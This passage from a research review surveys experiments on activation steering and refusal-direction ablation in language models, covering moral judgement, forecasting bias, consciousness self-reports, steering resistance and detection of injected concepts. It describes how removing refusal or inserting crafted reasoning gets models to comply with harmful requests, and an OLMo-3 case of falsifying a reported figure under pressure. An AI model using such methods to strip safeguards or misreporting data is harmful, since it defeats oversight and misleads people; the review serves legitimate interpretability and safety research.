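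Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that Llama's refusal draws on broad moral content, so removing its refusal direction also removes some of that content and damages moral judgement. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data, developers and tokenisers. With so few models, any of these differences could explain the pattern.

The Llama result also shows that the angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether removing one will affect the other. At the token just before the answer, the refusal and judgement directions are almost perpendicular in both Llama (cosine 0.08) and OLMo-3 (0.10), but removing refusal clearly impaired judgement only in Llama.

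Qwen falls between the two. Its refusal responds to more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs of requests were too few to show whether refusal depends on as much moral content as judgement does. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational. While the model reasons, its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the remaining moral content. Ablation never removed its refusals cleanly, so the results don't show what would remain without them.

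However, Reblitz-Richardson found that inserting a ready-made analysis into GPT-OSS's reasoning can change its decision. When the analysis described harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all seven. When the analysis excused harmful requests that the model normally refused, the model complied with six out of ten, and with five in a repeat. Its refusal depends partly on how its reasoning describes the request, even when someone else wrote that reasoning.

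### Judging an act wrong is not declining to help

OLMo-3's judgement score stayed stable after ablation, so the model can still pick the morally right option in a scenario. But it no longer refused any of the requests in the test, so the score isn't evidence that this judgement restrains it.

The link between moral understanding and compliance was weak even before ablation. OLMo-3 complied with borderline requests 77% of the time when it had understood the moral content and 73% of the time when it had not. If understanding restrained compliance, the first figure would be lower than the second.

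*Principled Under Pressure* examines the same gap in unsteered models. Each of its 248 scenarios comes in two versions, one asking what a person should do and one putting the model in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital will lose a bonus that pays for three jobs unless its average emergency-room wait is below 30 minutes. The true average is 38 minutes. OLMo-3 consistently answered that the employee reporting it should enter 38, but when put in the employee's place, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

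In the scenarios that passed screening, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five, more often than in versions without the pressure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap. Tulu 3 starts from the same pretrained Llama weights but showed no detectable gap, which suggests that the difference comes from post-training.

When OLMo-3 and Llama reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices came closer to their own judgements. But the reasoning mainly moved OLMo-3 toward whatever rule the scenario stated, even when following it would harm someone who was absent. A model that has lost its refusals might also behave better if it reasoned first, but these experiments used models with their refusals intact.

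Some reluctance may also survive in another form. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) gives models a way to end a conversation, for example by calling a tool. Three publicly available versions of Qwen3-8B with the refusal direction removed refused less than the original but left without refusing much more often, though only with some exit methods. Part of this increase could come from how exits were counted, because where the original model both refused and left, a modified model that only left would add to the count of exits without refusal.

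### Decisions with nothing to refuse

If ablation removed only refusal, it should not affect a task that never prompts a refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this with stock forecasts. A model playing a fund's research director read analysts' briefs and a debate about a company listed in Warsaw, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence and wrote a one-sentence "confession" against its own decision.

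Fafuła compared Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with abliterated versions, in which a community developer had edited the weights to delete the refusal direction. The four models made 21,600 bets, covering 60 companies and 18 weeks with five samples of each decision. The unedited models never refused.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
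| Mean stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Length of confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Bets with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

Both edited models were more optimistic given the same evidence. The difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so the market's rise over the whole period can't explain it. Neither model became better at forecasting. Optimism was the only effect that Fafuła predicted in advance and confirmed. A planned test of very low confidence failed because almost no answers fell in that range, and Fafuła finalized the list of uncertainty words only after collecting the data.

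Qwen's confidence rose by about a tenth of the scale, while Gemma's average fell only slightly. However, the share of Gemma's answers with a confidence of 0.60 or lower grew from 16% to 30%, a noticeable change in the distribution that the average barely reflects.

A side effect like this is unsurprising, given how ablation works. It acts on every input, including harmless ones. If r is the refusal direction and harmless text typically extends along it by m₀, then for that text ablation is nearly the same as steering with a constant vector:

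h − (h·r)r ≈ h − m₀r

The push is small only if m₀ is close to zero, and Marshall and colleagues warn that it often isn't. Both m₀ and the effect of moving along r could differ between models, so the same edit might raise confidence in one and lower it in another. Nobody has tested this explanation for the forecasts. As a related check, Fafuła suggests measuring whether the refusal direction overlaps with a direction for optimism or caution.

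The experiment doesn't establish that refusal itself is linked to optimism. Fafuła compared each model only with its edited version, so a random edit of the same size might have had a similar effect. The developer hasn't published the exact procedure, so the edited models may differ in other ways. All the decisions came from one task, in Polish, with the model in an assigned role.

### How stable judgement and changed forecasts fit together

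The results from OLMo-3 and the forecasting task are compatible, partly because they measure different things. The judgement test scores accuracy, which didn't improve in the forecasts either, but the models did lean in a different direction when the evidence was inconclusive. A moral equivalent would be a model that still recognises clear wrongs but gives people the benefit of the doubt more often in ambiguous cases, a change that a test of right and wrong answers could easily miss.

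The forecasting task is also far more sensitive than the moral judgement test. A shift of 7.4 percentage points would amount to three or four of the 48 moral scenarios. Llama's 15-point drop in judgement had a 95% interval of 6 to 25 points, so a test of this size can't reliably detect changes as small as those in the forecasts. The test could have missed a shift in OLMo-3's judgement as large as the one in Qwen's optimism.

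These experiments suggest that removing refusal can leave moral knowledge largely intact, at least in OLMo-3, while changing how a model decides ambiguous cases. Because the experiments used different models, it would help to test OLMo-3 on a large set of ambiguous moral cases before and after removing refusal, and to compare the results with those from ablating random directions.

### What the model says about its own mind

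Removing refusal can also change how a model describes itself, by very different amounts in different models. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, removed the refusal direction from three models and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, whether they were conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether they had a soul. The average rating rose from 2.17 to 4.77, and one model accounted for most of the increase.

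| Before and after ablation | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 3%, 82% | 2%, 83% | 2%, 83% |
| "Are you conscious?" | 5.34, 6.29 | 1.88, 7.56 | 0.00, 0.15 |
| "Are you an agent?" | 4.92, 6.30 | 2.91, 7.83 | 0.05, 3.37 |
| "Are you a person?" | 2.64, 4.42 | 1.04, 7.38 | 0.00, 0.11 |
| Mind in cars, televisions and other technology | 4.84, 5.78 | 0.82, 3.81 | 0.01, 1.25 |

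All three models lost their refusals to almost the same degree, but Gemma-2-9B kept denying that it was conscious or a person, while Gemma-2-2B reversed its answers. Losing refusal evidently doesn't determine whether a model's self-description changes.

Post-training teaches both refusals and denials of consciousness, which is one reason to expect some connection between them. *Who Put the I in AI?* reports that in the training data of small OLMo 2 models, the phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 0.28 times per billion tokens of pretraining text and more than 2,000 times per billion tokens of the example conversations used for fine-tuning. Model size may matter too. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) reports that larger models are less likely to claim inner experience if they have had post-training, but finds no such effect of size among base models. This fits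 the contrast between the two Gemmas, although that study did not ablate refusal.

Kim and colleagues argue that safety training suppresses models' general tendency to attribute minds. After ablation, the models also attributed more mind to animals, mountains and televisions, and expressed more belief in ghosts and God. Their answers to survey questions about values, hope and well-being moved closer to human answers. Their performance on tests of reasoning about other people's mental states did not change significantly.

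The ablated models may simply have become more likely to say yes or give high ratings. Fafuła similarly suspects that the optimism in the forecasts could be part of a more general positivity. Kim and colleagues did ask about physical properties, such as a robot's durability, but they used those questions only to compare directions in the activations. If ablated models gave higher ratings on those questions too, the change would have little to do with minds. The behavioural experiments also lack a comparison with random ablations.

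Ablation may also affect how models assess their own answers. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found that models without the refusal direction largely stop distinguishing answers they intended from answers an attacker had started for them, though removing a random direction often weakened the distinction too. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that ablating refusal made five models better at another kind of self-monitoring, detecting concepts that researchers had injected into their activations.

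Kim and colleagues did not ask the model for its name or maker. A model could rate itself as conscious and still say that it is Gemma, an AI from Google. Arditi and colleagues saw no change in chat personality in their preliminary tests, which suggests that the basic self-description survives ablation. A much better test would be to ask ablated models the "Who are you?" questions from the Assistant Axis experiments.

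## Models that return to the task while steering continues

Most of the experiments so far gave each answer a single label, such as refusal or compliance. But a model writes its answer one token at a time, so it can start badly and then recover. McKenzie and colleagues steered five models toward irrelevant topics and measured how often the models restarted an answer and returned to the question while still being steered.

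### Pushing a how-to answer off topic

The researchers asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. Without steering, all five answered well, averaging 88 to 92 out of 100, and none restarted an answer in 7,892 trials, so steering causes the restarts that occur under it.

For each steered answer, the researchers picked a random SAE latent from those that passed two filters. The first filter excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's normal answers to that question, so that steering would pull the model off topic. The second excluded latents with abstract labels, because a drift toward "Hawaiian tourism itinerary descriptions" is easier to recognise than one toward turning down requests diplomatically.

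A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts and scored every attempt. It counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly started over, with words like "Wait, that's not right". Four other judge models also found by far the most restarts in the largest model.

### How often the model recovers

Llama-3.3-70B produced 4,877 steered answers. About 360 of them (7.4%) contained a restart, and in about half of those the last attempt scored higher than the first:

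0.074 × 0.51 ≈ 0.038

The recovery rate was therefore 3.8%. The other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and recovered in less than 1%.

A recovery only requires a higher score, so the final answer can still be flawed. On the probability question steered toward body positions, the first attempt scored 0 and the next only 75, partly because it still brought in Snell's law, a rule from optics. AE Studio, the company where most of the researchers work, overstates the result in its summary, *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, which describes the model as "completely ignoring the ongoing distraction".

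Recovery also depends on steering strength. When the researchers varied it, recoveries were most common slightly below the level they used in the main experiment.

The effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders. The researchers also steered Llama-3.3-70B with 62 vectors made from its activations on random Wikipedia articles. The model recovered in 3.6% of 278 answers, with a 95% interval of 2.0% to 6.5%.

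### What triggers a restart

A model might restart because it detects the disturbance in its activations or because it detects that its own text is off topic. McKenzie and colleagues used prefilling to separate these explanations. They put the opening of a steered, off-topic answer at the start of a new answer and let Llama-3.3-70B continue without steering.

| Off-topic opening supplied | Steering | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
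|---|---|---|---|
| 500 characters | Off | 7.0% | About 95% |
| 1,100 characters | Off | 13.5% | About 95% |
| 1,500 characters | Off | 11.3% | About 95% |
| 2,000 characters | Off | 11.9% | About 95% |
| None | On throughout | 2–3% | About 50% |

The model still restarted with the steering off, when there was no disturbance to detect. Off-topic text is enough to cause a restart, so the restarts are not evidence of an internal monitor. An internal signal might still contribute when the steering is on, but these rates can be explained without one.

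Steering clearly makes the correction less likely to succeed. It may also make restarts rarer, but that is less certain. The researchers needed long off-topic passages for this test, so they could not use questions on which the steered model had restarted early. That selection lowers the steered model's restart rate, and the 7.4% rate from the main experiment is within the range for the unsteered model.

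### Staying on topic afterwards

After a restart, the answer contains some on-topic sentences, and these make further on-topic sentences more likely. McKenzie and colleagues measured how much of the recovery this explains, using 447 answers in which Llama-3.3-70B had recovered. A judge scored the relevance of the text under three conditions, all with the steering on:

- With no on-topic text to build on, the continuation scored 8.7.
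- After an on-topic passage written without steering, and as long as the text that followed the model's own correction, the continuation scored 30.4.
- The text that the model wrote after its own correction scored 54.5.

The share of the improvement that on-topic text explains is:

(30.4 − 8.7) / (54.5 − 8.7) ≈ 0.47

About half of the improvement remains unexplained. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may be more useful context than a generic passage because it marks the earlier text as a mistake. Restarting might also activate other mechanisms in the network, or the network might use the disturbance as a cue for what to suppress.

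Selection could also explain some of it. The researchers count an answer as steering resistance only if the later attempt scores higher than the first. If all 447 answers met that definition, the 54.5 averages only attempts that had already succeeded, while the 30.4 averages new continuations, good and bad. A fairer comparison would cut each answer off just after the correction, generate the rest several times under steering, and average all the results, which might shrink the unexplained half.

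### Latents associated with restarts

To find parts of the network that contribute to restarts, the researchers compared the model's activations on correctly matched questions and answers with those on shuffled pairs, and identified 26 latents. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts scored about the same as before, so the latents seem to affect whether the model restarts rather than how far it drifts at first. Removing random latents that were similarly active did not reduce recoveries (4.2%).

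McKenzie and colleagues deliberately avoid calling these latents off-topic detectors. Only about half were clearly more active on mismatched answers. The latents' labels include hesitation in speech, transitions between technical definitions, and the acknowledgments sections of academic papers. The latents that were more active on matched answers also seemed to matter, since removing only those reduced restarts too. About three quarters of restarts remained after the researchers removed the full set.

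A check on 20 new questions gives only weak support. Recoveries fell from 5.0% to between 2.9% and 3.8%, depending on which latents the researchers removed. With about 240 answers per condition, that means 12 recoveries dropped to between 7 and 9, which could easily be chance.

### Prompting and training for restarts

The researchers added one sentence telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. This had a much larger effect than removing the latents. In Llama-3.3-70B, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. The share of restarts that improved the answer hardly changed, going from about 51% to 47%. The effect was smaller in smaller models.

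Fine-tuning had a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that went off topic and then returned to the question. One started with fractions, switched to Roman aqueducts, and went back to fractions after acknowledging the mistake. They trained the model only on the correction and what followed, so that it would not learn to go off topic. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but its restarts succeeded at about the same rate.

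A model can therefore learn to write "wait, that's not right" without getting better at answering under steering. This result comes from one training recipe on one small model, which was never steered during training. Training the model with steering on might teach it to counteract the vector itself, and McKenzie and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Compensation inside the network

Counting explicit restarts misses cases where the model returns to the topic without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect gradual returns, but a human rater often disagreed with its scores. The judge scored 28 answers above 7 out of 10 for recovery, and the human scored only a quarter of those above 5. The researchers therefore left the judge's results out of their main claims.

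Other researchers have studied silent compensation by damaging a network and measuring how its later layers respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on a different prompt. This removed the layer's support for the model's preferred next token. A later attention layer then supported that token more, and later MLP layers, which normally suppress it, suppressed it less. These changes restored about 70% of the token's lost score in the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest.

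The effect is less tidy on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads in several model families and measured:

self-repair = (actual change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, sometimes more than making up for the lost contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from the network's normalisation step, which divides the activation vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division scales up whatever is left, without any mechanism for detecting damage.

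Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this argument to the parts of the network that respond. They had four models judge statements true or false, and gradually turned down the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. With λ = 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for a reversed one, the contribution E of a later unit to the verdict was close to a straight line:

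E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose a unit has own = 1 and γ = −3. It normally contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which opposes the verdict, but with the signal removed it contributes +1. It then looks like a backup, although its response to the signal follows the same rule as before. Of 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights of this kind. The fitted lines also predicted the effects of intermediate doses left out of the fit. A backup that switched on only after damage would have produced a bend instead.

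These experiments removed signals, whereas steering usually adds one. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added concept vectors to Llama-3.1-8B and tracked them through the network. The added component shrank over later layers, and the activations moved back toward their unsteered course. Llama-3.1-8B is one of the models that almost never restarted under steering, so a model that rarely restarts may still compensate. But Hahami and colleagues added each vector only to selected tokens of the prompt, while McKenzie and colleagues added theirs at every token of the answer, which gives the network more to cancel.

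Networks also tend to absorb small disturbances of any kind. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that they absorb disturbances less well along directions for recognisable concepts, such as gender or sentiment, than along mixtures of two such directions. This makes steering harder to resist, because steering vectors are usually concept directions. The difference is small, though. The paper's fitted curves imply that a disturbance along an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be only about 5% larger than one along either direction alone to have the same effect.

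### Are larger models harder to steer?

Llama-3.3-70B was the largest model that McKenzie and colleagues tested, and the only one that recovered at a noticeable rate. Its size could explain this, but they also steered it earlier, 41% of the way through the network compared with 48% to 62% for the others, so it had more layers left in which to respond. They chose the earlier layer partly because it gave clearer examples of recovery. With five models from two families, they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training.

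The usual evidence that size matters comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered three Llama 2 models toward and away from refusal on multiple-choice questions, and fitted a curve to the largest effect in each, with x as billions of parameters:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

This gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion and 0.08 for the 70-billion. Nearly all of the decline occurs between the two smaller models. The curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three model sizes, so a close fit is weak evidence for a general relationship. Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional computation in larger models may "drown out" the vector, but they did not test this.

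Other results point in different directions:

- In the Pythia family, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that 5 of 23 concepts were steerable at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with little gain after 2.8 billion.
- *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features related to refusal in Gemma 2. Within the range of strengths tried, 88 of 100 features were steerable in the 2-billion-parameter model and 73 of 75 in the 9-billion one. Both tests used layer 20, which is much nearer the end of the smaller network.
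- *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) detected no trend across Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters. Steering still had a clear effect in five models with 24 to 72 billion.

Ablating the refusal direction also worked in the 72-billion-parameter model that Arditi and colleagues tested. There is no good evidence that steering generally stops working as models grow, and the restarts in Llama-3.3-70B may be specific to that model.

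### From topic to character

A steered model may be less likely to return to its trained character than to the topic, because text in another persona, unlike off-topic text, may not visibly conflict with the question. When Lu and colleagues asked a steered Qwen model its name, it answered "Alex Carter", which was false but on topic. McKenzie and colleagues also limited what their experiment can show by excluding latents with abstract labels. They mostly excluded latents for how an assistant behaves, which are the most relevant to identity.

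They name steering toward harmful content and honesty-related concepts as the most important untested cases. Later and related work shows little sign of recovery in these cases. When Cao and colleagues stopped steering after three tokens of the answer, models still often complied with harmful requests. This resembles the prefilling test, except that the steered activations from the prompt could still influence the rest of the answer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to amplify, whereas steering often failed to impose complex formatting rules. Safety training evidently did not make those three behaviours especially hard to steer.

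Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, came closer to a direct test. They fine-tuned models to report when they had been steered, then checked whether this also helped the models withstand steering. They steered five models toward specific wrong answers on 150 factual questions, and all five gave those answers more often after the training. For example, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma 2 9B and from 24.2% to 28.6% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Part of the increase occurred because the original models produced garbled text under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

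For the safety test, Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered Qwen 2.5 32B toward complying with harmful requests. The trained version complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every steering strength. However, the training had already raised compliance without steering from 1% to 23%, so damage to the model's safety training could explain most of the gap. Greater sensitivity to steering would then explain at most 10 to 14 points.

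These results show that training a model to report steering does not make it resistant to steering. They don't show whether an ordinary model would stop partway through a harmful answer, or correct a false name, while the steering continued. Researchers could test this by repeating the prefilling and matched-prefix tests with harmful answers and false self-descriptions in place of off-topic text.

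### When the steering is meant to help

Developers can also steer a model to be more honest or less harmful, and resistance could weaken that steering too. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model can't distinguish a helpful vector from a hostile one. If a model restarts because its text doesn't match the request, the purpose of the steering makes no difference. An honesty vector would probably cause few restarts when the user wants an honest answer, but it could cause them when a system prompt tells the model to deceive, which is when the vector is most useful. Anyone who can write the prompt could also add an instruction to stay on track, and so might weaken a safety intervention without access to the model's activations.

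So far, this problem looks manageable in Llama-3.3-70B, the model that showed the most resistance. It recovers from 3.8% of attempts to steer it off topic, but it can evidently still respond to helpful steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gave it system prompts that called for dishonest or dismissive answers, and used steering to restore the opposite behaviour.

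Compensation that doesn't show in the output may be a bigger obstacle. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), steering with SAE features to correct medical errors changed none of the model's outputs. The paper suggests that later layers may have compensated for the change, or that the network may store the same information in several layers, so that changing one copy has no effect. Tracking how much of the added vector remains in later layers, as Hahami and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

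## Whether models notice that they are being steered

McKenzie and colleagues showed that off-topic text alone can make a model restart its answer, so a model can correct itself without detecting any change to its activations. But to defend its identity deliberately, a model steered to call itself Alex Carter would have to recognise that the name came from outside intervention and not from a role it had reason to play. Researchers have tested a simpler version of this ability, mostly with single words instead of whole characters.

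### Asking about an injected thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced a test called concept injection, which steers a model with a vector for a known concept and asks whether it notices. For the word "bread", the vector is:

v = h("Tell me about bread") − (mean of h for the same prompt with other words)

Lindsey told several Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their minds. He then asked each model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about, and added a vector representing a concept while the model read the question and wrote its reply. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a steered model tends to bring up the concept anyway, and could work out that something was wrong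 by reading its own words.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one.

The test works only in a narrow range of strengths, with most successes at 2 and 4. The model usually detected nothing when the steering was weaker, and the concept dominated its reply when the steering was stronger. For instance, under a strong "vegetables" vector, Opus 4.1 said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Lindsey describes this as the model losing its sense of identity. In other failures, the model denied the injection but still showed its effects, as when it followed a denial by saying that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

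Steering strong enough to displace the assistant may also disable the model's ability to notice it, which would make it hard for the model to defend its identity deliberately. Someone steering a model in secret also wouldn't explain the procedure first. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

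Steering can make a model describe a word inserted into its output as intentional. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer with a random word and then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. It usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected a vector for the word into the model's earlier activations, it more often answered that the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. The model seems to check its output against its earlier activations. This helps against words that an attacker inserts, but steering changes the activations that the check relies on.

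### Training a model to report steering

A little training can make detection reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open-weight models to report injections of 500 concepts, then tested them on 121 new ones. Training took about four hours per model on one GPU. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of injections to detecting 95.5%, and it named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected only 43.3%. None of the seven models reported an injection when there was none.

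Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that a network should be able to learn this because steering shifts activations in a consistent direction. In the simplest case:

detectability = (size of the shift along v) / (usual spread of activations along v)

A shift of 6 stands out if activations usually vary by about 1 in that direction, but not if they vary by 10. Ordinary conversations already move a model's activations along the Assistant Axis, so a push along that axis might be harder to notice than a push along a "bread" vector, though the experiments did not test this.

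The trained models learned to detect only some kinds of disturbance. The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B with vectors built for the same concepts by other methods. Detection was at least 64% for methods whose vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more with the kind used in training, and at most 9% for those below 0.3. The model did not detect 94% of random vectors of matching length. However, the training data included random vectors with "no injection" as the correct answer, so the researchers had partly trained the model to be this selective.

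The training had harmful side effects, although half of the data was ordinary instructions meant to preserve the models' abilities. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The training also made Qwen 2.5 32B refuse fewer harmful requests, even without steering.

### How the signal reaches the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a later study that Lindsey also worked on, looks at detection in models without this training, mainly Gemma 3 27B. At the best setting, Gemma detected about 38% of injections across 500 concepts and made no false reports. The study traces this ability to two groups of features.

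The "evidence carriers" lie mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the activations move further in the direction it responds to. The "gates", in later layers, push the model toward answering "No" by default, and the carriers suppress them. A simplified version of the circuit is:

push toward "No" = max(0, g − c₁ − c₂ − …)

Here g is the gate's default strength and each c is the evidence from one carrier. If g is 5 and three carriers contribute 1, 1.5 and 2, the gate's push falls to 0.5, and the model can answer "Yes".

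Interventions on the features support this account. Resetting the gates to their unsteered values during steering cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' steered values into unsteered runs made Gemma falsely report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. No small group of carriers was essential, because hundreds of thousands each contribute a little. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, so a model can detect an injection but misidentify the concept.

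Post-training seems to create the ability to detect steering. The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B began to tell the two cases apart only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

Gemma detected steering most reliably when it spoke as the assistant. Reversing or removing the conversational roles weakened detection, and asking for a story about an AI led to false reports. Steering a model out of its assistant persona might therefore also make it worse at noticing the steering, which would leave it less able to defend its identity. The study used vectors for words and did not test this possibility.

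### The tension with refusal

Post-training also appears to suppress models' reports of being steered. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a fairly low steering strength, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. Four other models improved by less, and removing a random direction of the same size mostly didn't help. Training models to prefer answers that affirm inner states over answers that deny them had a similar effect.

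*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives as the likely explanation that models learn to deny having thoughts, including injected ones. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that removing refusal made models rate themselves as more conscious. It also suggests that detection rates can be low because models deny injections they have registered. The same paper describes work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which signs of detection appeared in the middle layers but faded before the output. Giving the model an accurate account of how such introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%.

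Refusal and detection are at least partly separable. The gates still worked after the researchers removed the refusal direction. The researchers also trained a constant vector that raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, while jailbreak success rose only from 40.2% to 42.6%. The jailbreak test could show little loss of refusal, though, because Gemma already refused only 10% of the prompts.

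The constant vector also made Gemma worse at a related task, recognising text that someone else had inserted into its side of the conversation. Its success rate fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. Evidently, a model can get better at reporting injected concepts without gaining a general ability to tell what is its own from what someone else has imposed.

### Is detection introspection?

Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and draws on that state internally, without inferring it from the model's own text. The report must also draw on a representation of the state as a state, such as "a thought about love" rather than just an impulse to say "love". He acknowledges having only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

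A steered model may say it notices the steering only because steering makes it say yes to everything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in small models with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and concluded that the usual yes-or-no test mostly measures this bias toward "yes". Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers.

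*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives another argument against this explanation. Suppose detection depended only on how far a vector extends along one "yes" direction, d. For two concept vectors a and b:

d·(b − a) = −d·(a − b)

At most one of these can be positive, so steering with a − b and with b − a should not both trigger detection. But in Gemma, both did for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

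Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a harder objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which is that a model can pass Lindsey's test without detecting that anyone has tampered with its activations. Every injected state in the test is also unusual, so the model only has to notice that something is odd. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and must keep bringing it up.

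Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B passed the original two-way test, but they also reported injected thoughts in the gaslight condition. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 48.5% of gaslight trials but only 10.9% of trials with real injections. Singh and colleagues then let the models choose a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows.

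| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama clearly reacted to the injections but could barely identify them as injections. When it reported any interference, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% after a manipulated prompt. This difference is small given how widely the results varied between concepts. It also performed near chance with the other wording.

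I don't think this failure tells us much about access to internal states specifically. Llama called most of the manipulated prompts normal, even though the manipulation was in plain text, so it may have misunderstood the task. The injections were also very early in the network. In the main experiment, Llama did best with injections at layer 2 of 80, where a concept vector may be hard to distinguish from a word in the prompt. Singh and colleagues did try later layers, but they could not test Claude, which did best with much later injections, so their results don't transfer easily to it.

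They argue that passing the two-way test is not evidence of introspection, but they do not claim that the models lack it. Even passing the three-way test would not settle whether the models introspect. A simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is unusually long could be accurate without representing the model's state as its own.

Lindsey already concedes part of this by suggesting an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism. Another of his experiments partly answers the objection. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. Every Claude model he tested did both well above chance. Claude can therefore distinguish an injected concept from the text when told which one to report, though this is easier than deciding whether an injection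 has occurred.

The gates and carriers are the kind of internal evidence that Singh and colleagues ask for, and they make it harder to dismiss detection as a quirk of wording. But the circuit responds to unusual activity in many directions, as a general anomaly detector would, so the evidence that the model has an internal detector is stronger than the evidence that it represents having been tampered with.

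This matters for identity because an ordinary system prompt that assigns a role can also put a model in an unusual state. A model that can't tell the effects of such a prompt from those of steering would have trouble resisting steering without also resisting legitimate role-play.

### From noticing to resisting

None of these studies shows a model noticing steering and then resisting it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this most directly. They trained models to report steering, but the training did not make the models resistant to it.

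The network seems to produce its report of being steered and the rest of its answer by separate routes. In Gemma 2 9B, the layers after the injection gradually turn the changes caused by different concepts toward one shared direction, which leads to the report. The average cosine similarity with that direction rises from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the last layer. But this signal doesn't cancel the steering vector's effect on the rest of the answer.

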